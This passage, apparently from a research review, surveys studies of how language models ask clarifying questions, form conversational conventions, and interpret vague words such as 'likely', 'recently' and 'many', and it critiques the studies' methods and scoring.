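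The figure is for a model that is now several generations old, and it partly depends on how the researchers counted acknowledgements. They counted a message as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else. People in a chat often send "I see" by itself. One of GPT-3.5's replies started "I can understand why that would make you feel down" but couldn't count because it went on to give advice.

Shaikh and colleagues blamed training on people's preferences between answers, which they found reduced grounding acts. Their comparison of two versions of a Mistral model gave mixed results. With preference training, follow-up questions were less common (16 per cent of messages instead of 20), but acknowledgements were more common (19 per cent instead of 12). Changing the prompt had a larger effect, raising GPT-3.5's rate of follow-up questions from 11 to 42 per cent, well above the human rate. This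 suggests that the model was capable of a higher rate than its default.

### Rifts in real conversations

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat logs. They compared these with MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues in which a person plays the assistant in tasks such as booking a hotel. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the turns.

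| | Conversations with models | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|
| User's turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant's turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User's turns that correct a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User's follow-ups for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |
| Assistant's turns that give more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

According to the paper's abstract, models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification. But the humans in this comparison were the users the models were answering, who have a different job. The human assistants in MultiWOZ clarified as rarely as the models did, so the figure doesn't show that a person in the model's place would have asked more. The contrast in follow-up questions is much larger. The rate of corrections is even more worrying, because it suggests that the models often acted on a wrong interpretation. However, Shaikh and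 colleagues warn that direct comparison is difficult because the tasks differ.

Users were more likely to correct the model or reword a request if they had done so in their previous turn. In WildChat, the chance rose from 12 per cent at the outset to 30 per cent after such a turn, and in Bing Chat it rose from 8 to 32 per cent. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, for example because the model keeps building on its wrong answer. Some requests may also simply be hard, so that both the first attempt and the second fail.

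To build a benchmark, the researchers trained a small model to predict from a request alone whether the user would later correct, clarify or follow up. They chose 1,740 requests for which its predictions were confident and correct. A model passes if it asks a clarifying or follow-up question where the label calls for one, and asks nothing otherwise. Models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 23 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from random choice. They scored 96 per cent on requests that needed no question and 2 per cent on the rest, because they hardly ever asked one. The smallest Llama model tested scored 54 per cent when the researchers used the predictions to decide whether to add an instruction to ask. Other researchers have trained models to ask such questions.

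Some of the labels are debatable. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as needing a clarifying question, so a model that listed the common causes and explained how to tell them apart would fail. Many users would be satisfied with that answer, and by Clark and Brennan's account it would be a good next turn.

### Failing to ask and failing to keep track

A model may keep track of what it and the user both understand even if its replies never include clarifying questions. Developers have trained models to answer at once, so a model could register that the meaning of "recent" is unsettled, interpret it as the past two years and not mention the choice. Counting clarifying questions can't distinguish this from a failure to register that the meaning is unsettled.

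False assumptions provide a better test, because a model can correct one in its first answer without asking anything. Lachenmaier and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two small open models 882 questions about German political parties, each containing a false assumption. One question asked whether voters resented the far-right AfD's opposition to permanent border controls, which the party in fact supports. Llama replied that many voters were angry about it. The researchers also asked about the facts directly, to check whether a model that left a mistake uncorrected could still give the party's actual position. They concluded that the models had significant difficulty rejecting users' false beliefs. Training to answer at once can't fully explain this difficulty, but a reluctance to contradict the user, which people also have, might.

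### Whether models keep to an agreed usage

Two papers from 2026 used tangram games to study how GPT-5 (August 2025) uses agreements reached earlier in a conversation. Their findings seem to conflict.

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had pairs describe ten figures to each other, five times each, with feedback after every attempt. Each pair was two people, two copies of GPT-5, or one of each. The participants weren't told what kind of partner they had.

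| | Correct choices, first block | Correct choices, last block | Words per description, first and last blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 → 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 → 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 in the last |

The copies of GPT-5 did badly at first and then almost perfectly, so they evidently learned something from the exchange. With people, GPT-5 often failed to take up the short names its partner proposed. It mostly described shapes and angles, whereas people said what a figure looked like. It also didn't clearly stay closer to a description that had just worked for a human partner than to one that had failed. In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use comparisons and shorten its messages. Its messages became as short as people's and it reused successful descriptions more, but mixed pairs were still less accurate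 than human pairs. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to see the figures in a similar way before they can build on each other's descriptions.

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 human pairs from an earlier study. The agents identified the right figure in 95 per cent of rounds, but their descriptions hardly got shorter, and they made more mistakes in later rounds. The researchers then created artificial pairs, whose members had no shared history, by matching rounds from different pairs that described the same figure at a similar stage. In real human pairs, about one turn in five contained a shared expression, while in artificial ones this was rare. Among the agents, 98 per cent of turns contained one whether the pair was real or artificial. The researchers concluded that the agents succeed without forming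 pacts.

The control is a good one, but the agents scored 98 per cent, so a real effect of shared history could hardly show. Their turns were about eight times as long as people's, and almost any two descriptions of that length will share some phrase. A finer measure, of how much shared wording each round contained, did show a modest difference. The agents also mentioned each figure fewer than two times on average, because a session ended as soon as one of them revealed a hidden label. The results are therefore compatible with those of Jones and colleagues, whose GPT-5 pairs had five attempts at every figure.

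A model that writes long messages may still be able to form pacts. People shorten their descriptions partly because talking takes effort, but a model has no such incentive unless developers provide one. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes models trained both to be understood and to use few words. When these models played games about photographs with people, the models' messages became 41 per cent shorter while communicative success rose by 16 per cent. Models trained for success alone used 7 per cent more words as the game went on. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that training on natural human conversations, without the games, also improved models' performance at these games.

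A cut-off for "recent" should be easier for a model to keep than a name for a tangram, because a date doesn't depend on how anyone sees a picture. Researchers could test whether a model keeps one by using the control from Wang and colleagues. One user would agree with the model on two years and another on four. Both conversations would then move to other matters before each user asked for recent papers on a related drug. If the lists differed as the agreements did, the model would be using what it had settled with each user. If the lists were the same, the agreements would have had no lasting effect, even though the model had accepted them.

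An explicit record could make lapses easier to catch. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) proposes that a system keep separate lists of pacts that are agreed, still under negotiation, and ruled out. The proposal concerns names for visible objects, but the same lists could hold standards. After the user's first objection, a four-year limit would be listed as ruled out and a two-year limit as still under negotiation. She could inspect the record and correct it.

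All these games took place in single sessions. A new conversation starts without the agreement unless the software has saved it and supplies it again. But the user agreed to two years only for one drug and one review, so a saved note that reads just "recent means the last two years" would mislead the model when she asks about recent changes in how hospitals are run.

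## Do models read vague words as people do?

When a user first writes to a model, the two haven't agreed on what her words mean, so the model has to start from how people in general use them. Researchers have compared how models and people interpret words for probability ("likely"), time ("recently") and quantity ("many"). They usually ask a group of people what a word means to them, average the answers, and check how close the model's answer is to that average.

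### Probability words

Sherman Kent of the CIA was the first to systematically study what probabilities people mean by "probable" or "almost certain". In 1990 Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz combined 20 such studies, covering 52 expressions, and researchers still use their averages as a standard.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, compared 19 models' answers with those averages. They asked each model ten times to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

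Nearly every model ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. The models' estimates for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" also matched people's and each other's. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37.

But 37 is a strange target, because it may not be what anyone means by "possible". In earlier surveys, some people took the word to mean a probability near 0 and others took it to mean one near 50. If three people in four meant 50 and the fourth meant 0, the average would be 37.5, and a model that answered 37 would be wrong about all of them. A model that answered 51 would be almost exactly right about three of the four.

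The models also treated opposites more symmetrically than people do. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their numbers would add up to 100.

| Pair | Sum for models | Sum for people |
|---|---|---|
| impossible, certain | 100 | 98 |
| very unlikely, very likely | 96 | 93 |
| improbable, probable | 91 | 84 |
| unlikely, likely | 96 | 85 |

The models give "unlikely" and "likely" probabilities that are on average about five points higher than people's. If a chatbot says side effects are "unlikely", a patient may therefore think them slightly less probable than the chatbot's number for that word.

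Petridis and colleagues found that models gave higher numbers than people for both positive and negative words, and both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). It is less clear that the bias is larger for negative words. The extra rise for those words averaged only 2.1 points (p = 0.05), and half the models showed a gap of 0.9 points or less. The gap was not statistically significant when the researchers asked the models to explain their numbers. The paper's abstract describes "a systematic upward bias for negative expressions", but in the body the researchers call the difference between negative and positive words suggestive rather than established.

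### The round-trip test

A model could give sensible numbers for these words and still use the words inconsistently in its own answers. To test this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a numerical probability and asked for a word or short phrase to describe it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If a model called 70 "likely" and later put "likely" at 75, its error was 5. They repeated this 150 times for each model and averaged the errors.

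A model that ignored the question and always came back to 50 would have an average error of about 25, because the starting numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A model that only ever answers with a few round numbers can't avoid some error either. If it uses *k* different numbers, the best it can do is to let each one cover a band 100/*k* wide. The starting number then lies, on average, a quarter of a band's width from the middle of its band, so the smallest possible average error is:

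(100/*k*) ÷ 4 = 25/*k*

The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | Different numbers used | Smallest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Larger models generally did better. Within the GPT-5 family, the error rose from 4.6 for GPT-5 to 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for nano. Nano, Mistral 7B and two other small models did worse than they would have by always answering 50. The researchers shuffled each model's final numbers 5,000 times to test whether those numbers depended on the starting numbers. They couldn't distinguish Mistral's results from chance, but nano's final numbers did depend on its starting numbers. When they asked nano to explain its numbers for "impossible", they found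 that it had sometimes read the scale backwards. A similar confusion may have caused errors in its round trips.

A good score shows only that a model uses and interprets these words consistently. A model that always called a 30 per cent chance "likely", and always read "likely" as 30 per cent, would score perfectly but mislead its users. The researchers didn't give people the same test, so it is unclear whether an error of 4.5 is better or worse than a person's.

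Asking for an explanation usually made a model's numbers more consistent across trials. With "possible", it made them less consistent for several of the stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. Petridis and colleagues suggest that explaining the word may bring out more than one reading of it. That would fit the split among people, but ten answers per model are too few to show whether the answers fall into two groups.

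These results all come from single words without a sentence around them, and the researchers used only one wording of each question. They note that a model's own belief about a statement can distort its reading of a word such as "likely". The human averages are more than 35 years old, so some of the gap could reflect changes in how people use the words.

Earlier models matched people less closely. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, used a more recent survey of 123 people and put the words in short passages. GPT-4 differed significantly from people on 12 of 17 expressions. Its median for "likely" differed from theirs by 15 points, although it matched them on "almost certain" and "about even". GPT-4's median for "we doubt" also differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts, and GPT-3.5's by 65. The human survey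 was in English, so it can't show how much of that difference also exists between English and Chinese speakers.

### "Just", "recently" and "a long time ago"

People use "recently" for longer after some events than others, as the survey about Tom's birthday and his wedding showed. *An Empirical Study on Vague Deictic Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Balcerak Jackson and colleagues, 2024), which reports that survey, also describes how people use "just", "some time ago" and "long time ago". People rated each sentence on a five-point scale from "Doesn't apply" to "Completely applies", which the researchers converted to numbers from 0 to 1.

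"Just" stops applying sooner than "recently". Both fully apply to a marriage four days ago, but "recently" fits a marriage four months ago better. "Some time ago" seems to have a vague start and a vague end, whereas "long time ago" has a vague start and no end. For brushing teeth, the ratings of "some time ago" rose to a peak and then fell as more time passed since the event.

The events came in the same order for every phrase. Ratings changed fastest for brushing teeth, then for birthdays, holidays and a year abroad, and slowest for getting married. A 1985 Dutch study by Van Jaarsveld and Schreuder found that people's use of such phrases depends on how long they think an event lasts and how often it happens. Duration alone can't explain the order here, because a year abroad lasts much longer than a wedding.

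People also rated the same sentence differently. When Kenneweg and colleagues later fitted curves to these ratings, the curves differed from individual ratings by 0.20 on average, not much less than the 0.25 between neighbouring points on the scale. For "some time ago", the average difference was 0.28. A model with a separate curve for every combination of phrase and event did no better overall, which suggests that much of the error came from differences between people rather than from a badly chosen curve.

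### TRAVELER and its scoring

The same group then built *TRAVELER*, a test for language models (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025). They generated lists of 5 to 100 dated household events, such as Tom eating risotto in the kitchen, and wrote 3,300 questions about them. A third of the questions gave an explicit date. Another third used expressions that depend on the date of the question, such as "yesterday" or "last month", or asked when something last happened. The rest used "just", "recently", "some time ago" or "long time ago".

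| Average score | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Relative to the present | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Vague | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

One might conclude that models understand dates fairly well and vague words badly. But a vague question has no single right answer, so the researchers had to score it differently. They surveyed 50 people about each of seven kinds of event and used the median rating as the probability *p* that a phrase applies to an event. For a question that begins "Did Tom", the answer "yes" earns the probability that the phrase applies to at least one matching event:

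score for "yes" = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) …

The answer "no" scores 1 minus the score for "yes". In the paper's example, Tom ate risotto in the kitchen two hours ago and also a week ago, and the question is whether he did so "a long time ago". The phrase doesn't apply at all to the meal two hours ago (*p* = 0), but people gave the meal a week ago a median rating of 0.75. "Yes" therefore scores 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0.75) = 0.75, and "no" scores 0.25.

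Even someone who knew exactly how people use the phrase could score only 0.75 here. If the median had been 0.5, any answer would have scored 0.5. An explicit question always allows a score of 1, so the average of 0.39 for vague questions is not directly comparable with the other two. The best possible score may be lower still for other kinds of question. Kenneweg and colleagues score questions such as "Who recently ate risotto?" similarly. If that means multiplying the probabilities for each person, and the phrase applies to Mary, Tom and the robot with a probability of 0.75 each, then naming all three scores 0.75³, or about 0.42.

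The formula also treats a rating as a probability. A median of 0.75 means the typical person thought the phrase "mostly applies". If those people had to choose between "yes" and "no", nearly all of them might say "yes", and a model that gave the same answer should score above 0.75.

The formula also wrongly treats events as independent. Suppose Tom ate risotto twice yesterday, an hour apart, and "recently" has a 0.5 probability of applying to each meal. The formula gives "yes" a score of 0.75. But if someone's cut-off for "recently" excludes one meal, it will nearly always exclude the other, so the score should stay close to 0.5.

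The highest achievable score may not be very low, because the events were spread over nine months and "just" clearly doesn't apply to a meal in January. But the surveys covered only the past two days for "just" and "recently", and the past week for the other phrases. Most events fall outside those periods, where the right value for "some time ago" is hard to guess. Nobody can tell how much of the shortfall comes from the models until someone works out what an ideal answerer would score.

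The drop from explicit to relative questions is easier to interpret, because both kinds have right answers. Vague scores fell by 19 to 34 points as the lists grew from 5 events to 100, so the models probably made some of the errors because they lost track of the list. The smaller Llama did slightly better than the larger one on vague questions but much worse on the others, which is another sign that the vague score measures something different.

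The four models date from early 2024, and nobody appears to have published results for newer ones. Current models may well make fewer mistakes with long lists, but a higher score would still be hard to interpret without knowing the ideal score. A simpler test would ask a model the original survey questions, with no list to search. Researchers could then compare the model's curve for each event with people's curve.

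### "Many", "most" and "a few"

Pictures let researchers compare the use of "many" with an actual count. In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) showed 203 people photographs containing between 2 and 100 objects of a given kind. Participants used a slider to rate the accuracy of statements such as "There are many apples in the image", giving 20,300 ratings in total. As the count rose, ratings for "many" and "a lot of" rose, while those for "few" and "a few" fell.

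The researchers tested five fairly small open models that read both text and images. They measured how likely each model was to produce each statement as a description of the picture. They also asked the models to rate the statements from 0 to 100 and, in a third test, to choose the most accurate one from a list.

Results depended heavily on the method. When the researchers measured the probability of each statement, the correlation with people's ratings for "many" was 0.52 for LLaVA-OneVision and −0.17 for Molmo. In the multiple-choice test, Molmo's correlation for "many" was 0.28. When asked for ratings, the models mostly answered at one end of the scale or the other and gave few of the intermediate ratings that a vague word calls for. Two LLaVA models accepted "some" whatever the count, perhaps because they interpreted "there are some apples" to mean only that there are apples.

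A model's use of a word can differ from its answers to questions about that word, so it may be misleading to say that a model reads "many" in a particular way. People's judgements about words may also differ from how they use them, but Wong and colleagues collected people's judgements but not examples of their usage, so we can't tell from their data whether the models are unusual in this.

A model can also misuse "many" because it has miscounted. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Montero, Moskvina and colleagues, 2025) separates miscounting from misunderstanding the word. The researchers showed 240 people and five models pictures of 100 shapes, some black squares and the rest white circles. Each person or model chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" to describe the squares, then estimated the proportion of squares. The researchers could then compare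 the chosen word with the estimate, even if the estimate was wrong. They ran the experiment in English, Greek, Russian, Spanish, Italian and Catalan.

The two models trained to reason step by step, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, estimated proportions well but still used the words differently from people. People most often used "most" for 91 to 100 per cent, while these models most often used it for proportions between 51 and 70 per cent. For "many", the middle half of answers ran from 40 to 80 per cent for people and from 30 to 50 per cent for the models. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason step by step, often wrongly used "most" for proportions of less than half.

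The result for "most" may not show a real preference. "Most" is literally true of any proportion over half, and if a model used it equally often for all of them, small differences in its estimates could decide which one ranked highest. People seem to keep "most" for proportions close to all, perhaps because they can use "many" for the rest. That would be an inference about what else a speaker could have said, of the kind the rational speech act model describes.

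Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?*, stated the numbers in the text so that no counting was needed. For example, they told people and 15 models that 234 out of 500 balls were yellow, and asked whether many of the balls were yellow. They looked for the proportion at which the answer changed from no to yes, and compared "many" and "few" with "more than half" and "less than half".

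The researchers expected models to do better with vague words than with exact ones, since models learn from how people use words and exact words call for arithmetic. But most models matched people more closely on the exact phrases. People needed about the same proportion of yellow balls for "many" whether there were 10 balls or 1,000. Most of the models needed a smaller proportion when there were more balls in total, as if a large number of yellow balls counted as "many" regardless of the proportion.

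This may not be a misunderstanding. "Many" can mean a large share or a large number, and 300 yellow balls out of 1,000 are many in the second sense. The question mentioned the total to suggest a share, and people interpreted "many" that way more consistently than the models did. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the experiment is better evidence about the word's ambiguity than about how well current models can interpret it.

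### Comparing the spread of answers

Some researchers have also compared the spread of answers, because an average doesn't show how far people disagree. Tang and colleagues found that when the passages were about a man or a woman, the numbers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave varied less than people's. For several expressions, including "improbable", one or both models gave almost the same number every time. Montero and colleagues found that the reasoning models' range for "many" was half as wide as people's.

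*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) compares whole distributions of answers using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the answers in one set would have to move to match the other set. Suppose half of a group of people put "possible" at 0 and half at 50, while a model always puts it at 25. The averages are identical, but every human answer would have to move 25 points to match the model's, so the Wasserstein distance is 25.

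These comparisons share a weakness, because they measure human spread across many people but model spread across repeated runs of one model. One person asked forty times might also give a narrow range. Montero and colleagues ran each model forty times to match the forty people they had for each language, and turned off random variation where they could. One would therefore expect a narrower range for "many" even if the model used the word exactly as some individual person does. Each participant described 19 pictures, so the researchers could compare a model's range with each person's own range, which would be a fairer test of whether the model's is unusually narrow.

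Whether a narrow range matters depends on what the model is doing. To describe a picture, a model needs only one consistent way of using "many", as a person has, but to interpret a request it also needs some estimate of how widely people differ. A model that always reads "recent" as two years could match the average and still give no weight to the possibility that a particular user means five. Researchers could test this by asking a model how many people out of a hundred would call an eighteen-month-old paper recent, then comparing its answer with a survey.

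### Matching an average and matching a person

The average is often a good guess about a stranger, so a model that matches the average use of a vague word may guess what a stranger means better than most people would. Suppose people's cut-offs for "recent" in some field follow a bell curve with an average of 24 months and a standard deviation of 10 months. A model that always uses 24 months will miss a randomly chosen user's cut-off by about 8 months on average. A human assistant who applied her own cut-off to everybody would typically miss by about 11 months, because her cut-off also tends to differ from the average.

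A model that uses the average cut-off of 24 months will still misread some users every time. A user whose cut-off is 6 months will get papers up to 18 months too old from every search, even though the model matches the average perfectly. The survey result also will not show whether the model keeps using 24 months after she tells it that its results are too old.

When speakers fall into distinct groups, the average is a poor guess at what someone means, even if that person is a stranger. Montero and colleagues found that, across all the Catalan speakers they studied, *uns quants* ("a few") and *alguns* ("some") covered the same range of proportions. Yet some speakers consistently used *uns quants* for smaller proportions than *alguns*, and others did the reverse. A model that treated the two as synonyms would match the overall pattern but misinterpret speakers in both groups.

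Ratings can exaggerate differences in how people understand a word. In the photographs study, differences between participants accounted for about twenty times as much variation as differences between kinds of object. Some of the variation between participants may only reflect how they use a slider, since one person may push it to the end for any statement she accepts and another may stop at three quarters. Wong and colleagues caution that averaging may hide meaningful differences between people, and suggest that others could use their ratings to study disagreement.

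Researchers could also use those ratings to test whether a model can match an individual person. Each participant rated 100 statements, so researchers could show a model 20 of one person's ratings and have it predict the other 80. The baseline would be the group's average, corrected for how that person uses the slider in general. A model that beat this baseline would have learned something about how that person uses "many".

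## Do models adjust a word's meaning to the context, and what do their internal states show?

Petridis and colleagues asked models what "likely" means outside any sentence. In a real request, the word comes with a date, a speaker and a task, and only some of these should affect its meaning. A model that let any nearby detail change its interpretation would be just as unreliable as one that ignored context entirely and, for example, interpreted "recently" the same way for brushing teeth and for weddings.

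### "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow"

Indexicals such as "I" are a good first test because a fixed rule usually determines what they refer to, whatever else the hearer knows about the people involved. Direct quotation changes who "I" refers to. If Peter says that I am smart, he is praising me, but if Peter says "I am smart", he is praising himself.

Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025), in *Un-considering Contextual Information*, used this contrast to test GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They had GPT-4o generate 100 sentences for each of "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow", and checked a quarter of the material themselves. Each sentence appeared with and without quotation marks and after each of two backgrounds, which made 1,600 questions. In one example, the narrator, Stephen, reports that "Adam thinks that I will get good grades". Stephen has just described Adam either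 as an encouraging friend or as someone who brags about outperforming everyone. "I" means Stephen in both cases, but the bragging makes "Adam" a tempting answer.

The models mostly interpreted "I" correctly, even when the background favoured the wrong answer. Their accuracy averaged 99 per cent without quotation marks. With them, GPT-4o and Gemini stayed above 94 per cent and Claude reached 89, but DeepSeek fell to 17 per cent when the background favoured the narrator. All four were less accurate with "you", especially when the background favoured the wrong answer.

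When "here" was unquoted, the models followed the background almost completely, scoring over 96 per cent with one kind of background and under 2 per cent with the other. In the paper's text, the high score goes with the misleading background, but this contradicts the paper's explanation, so the labels are probably swapped. Quotation marks helped, though scores still ranged from about 37 per cent for GPT-4o to over 97 per cent for DeepSeek.

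People might not do much better with "here". In a typical question, Andrew is sitting in a café in Los Angeles and recalls a visit to New York, where John told him that Chris "wanted to attend a conference here". By the rule, "here" means Los Angeles, where Andrew is speaking. But if Andrew has just said that his friends have attended surprisingly few conferences in New York, many readers might think he means New York, as they would in a novel. Oğuz and colleagues didn't test people on the questions, so we don't know how many would read it that way.

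The results for "tomorrow" are harder to excuse. If John said last summer, "Chris will have his visa appointment tomorrow," the appointment must be over by now. Yet Claude and Gemini always counted "tomorrow" from the day the narrator was speaking, with or without quotation marks, and GPT-4o did so 94 per cent of the time. The models therefore scored high without quotation marks and very low with them. A user who pastes in last month's email about "the recent outage" needs a model to count back from the date of the email. The four models date from 2024, so their scores are poor evidence of whether current models can do this.

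### A month without a year

People who mention a month without a year usually mean the nearest one that fits the tense. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, a forum post, lists questions where models broke this convention. GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" to the question in the title. It also answered "Yes" when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December, and "Enslaved" when asked for the social status of Alabama's Black population in June.

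Some of these answers may come from associations with particular dates. GPT-4.1 gave "yes" a probability of 100 per cent when asked whether the people ruling Germany on the 7th of December were Nazis, but 20 per cent when asked about the 12th. The attack on Pearl Harbor took place on 7 December 1941, so the date alone may have suggested the year. One commenter pointed out that people do this too. People who hear "Who attacked America on September 11th?" think of 2001 rather than last September.

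Another commenter had read the title as a question about December 2016, Obama's last full month in office. That reading is sensible, because someone asking about last December would have little reason to mention Obama, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to the question about mammoths. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning concluded that the user wanted to know whether mammoths had lived through Decembers at all, and did not mention the most recent one.

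The prompts didn't include the current date, so a model couldn't directly know which December was the most recent. One commenter couldn't reproduce the answers in Anthropic's chat application, where hidden instructions supply the date. But the missing date doesn't explain why GPT-4o gave fewer of the odd answers than GPT-4.1. The prompts also required a one-word answer, which discouraged models from asking which year the user meant, though GPT-5 with minimal reasoning sometimes replied "Year?" anyway. The post describes informal checks on a handful of questions, so it gives examples of a kind of misreading but doesn't establish how common it is.

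### From "slightly" to "drastically"

An agent that receives the instruction "slightly increase the budget" has to choose a number. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, studied how Claude Haiku 4.5 makes such choices. The model controlled how a team of architects divided its time among three tasks, with shares that had to add up to 100 per cent. Tabach asked it to increase the share for innovation, using one of ten words:

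- slightly, marginally
- somewhat, mildly
- moderately
- considerably, substantially
- significantly
- drastically, dramatically

Tabach chose the order, from weak to strong. Tabach ran each combination of word and situation 30 times at each of two randomness settings, for a total of 6,620 runs including a few control runs. The figures below come from the less random setting, but the main patterns were the same at both.

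At first Tabach didn't tell the model what share of their time architects currently spent on innovation. The instruction was only that they should spend slightly (or considerably, or drastically) more. The median answer was 50 per cent for each of the four weakest words and 70 for the two strongest. "Moderately" gave 45, perhaps because the model interpreted it as a call for restraint. So the model roughly followed the order of the words but often gave neighbouring words the same number.

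The 50 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the correct result of "slightly more" can't be known without the starting point. The figure may reflect an estimate of a reasonable share for innovation rather than of the size of a slight increase. Tabach notes that the experiment lacked a version with no adverb. If "increase innovation" also produced 50 per cent, the weak words would have had no effect.

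Tabach then stated the current share, using ten values from 0 to 89 per cent. The table shows how much of the variation in the ranked results is explained by the word and how much by the starting share. The figures come from separate tests, so they don't have to add up to 1.

| Starting share | Grouped by word | Grouped by starting share |
|---|---|---|
| All ten values | 0.079 | 0.782 |
| 25% or less | 0.653 | 0.125 |
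| 32% to 75% | 0.065 | 0.880 |

Tabach concludes that the current state outweighs the choice of word. But the ranked results are final shares, not increases, and a final share depends on the starting share even if the word has its full effect. For example, an assistant could give each word the same force every time, always adding 5 points for the five weaker words and 15 for the five stronger ones. From 10 per cent, she would end at 15 or 25, and from 75 per cent, she would end at 80 or 90. Over the nine starting shares up to 75 per cent, the starting share would account for about 96 per cent of the ordinary variance in her results, and the word for about 4 per cent.

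The gap between weak and strong words is better evidence. When the starting share was 0 or 5 per cent, strong words produced final shares about 40 points higher than weak ones. At 50 per cent the gap was 5 points, and at 75 per cent it disappeared, with all ten words giving a median of 80 per cent.

People would probably also take into account how much of the scale is left. If "slightly" meant closing a fifth of the distance to the maximum and "drastically" meant closing four fifths, the two words would give 20 and 80 per cent from a start of zero, but 80 and 95 per cent from a start of 75, so the gap would shrink from 60 points to 15. A person might narrow it further, since every point added to innovation has to be taken from the other two tasks. It seems less likely that people would treat a slight and a drastic increase as the same while a quarter of the scale was still free. Tabach had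 no human participants and plans a survey to test how people respond.

When the share started at 89 per cent, the model sometimes left it unchanged. The five weaker words always led to a small increase. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" never led to a change, and the model usually explained that the shares had to add up to 100. "Dramatically" led to a change in one run out of 30, but "drastically" did so in 28, with a median result of 91.2 per cent. A user would hardly expect the choice between these two words to determine whether the share changed. The model can reasonably decline to make a considerable increase, because none is possible from 89 per cent, but then it should also decline to make a drastic one.

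These results cover only increases, in one small model on one task. They are still useful evidence because they show that the effect of "slightly" disappears when the current share is high, which a survey question about the word wouldn't have revealed.

### Whose "likely"?

If Sonia says that rain is unlikely, a listener who has seen the forecast may disagree, but that shouldn't change how the listener interprets "unlikely". *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* describes a 2024 test of whether models separate what a speaker means from what the listener believes. The researchers wrote sentences in which a named person believes something is "likely", "possible" or "doubtful", using 14 such expressions in all. They asked 94 people and ten models how probable the statement was from that person's point of view.

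For statements about private matters that no outsider could check, such as whether Maria's boss has two pets, seven of the ten models gave numbers closer to the most common human answers than individual people typically did. For general-knowledge statements, the six best models gave the same expression a number 7 points lower on average when the statement was false than when it was true. The gap was 49.5 points for "possible". People showed a much smaller difference.

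On another 400 statements, taken from school science questions, nine of the ten models again gave lower numbers for false statements, by about 6 to 17 points. The researchers also give an example from ordinary use, in which ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages where scientists called a conclusion "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity drives climate change, but only that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccination and autism.

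The researchers attribute the gap to the model confusing its own belief with the speaker's. Part of the gap could instead come from a reasonable inference. Most people are more confident about true general-knowledge statements than about false ones, so a listener who knows only that Sonia called a true statement "possible" has some reason to guess that she leans towards believing it. In the rational speech act model, this would be a difference in the prior. Researchers could separate the two explanations by describing Sonia as badly informed about the subject. A sensible listener would then stop using the statement's truth to guess what she believes, while a model that confused its belief with hers would not.

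Nobody appears to have repeated the numerical test on newer models. In the nearest study, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) asked ten open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, even when X is false. Accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones with "believe", and 50 points lower with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

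Many of the errors seem to have come from checking whether X was true instead of answering the question asked. In 43 per cent of sampled responses, the model's written reasoning was mainly this kind of fact-checking. On false claims, those responses were right 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the others. When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check facts, accuracy on false claims rose from 48 to 81 per cent for verbs such as "believe" and "think". When they required fact-checking, it fell to 37 per cent.

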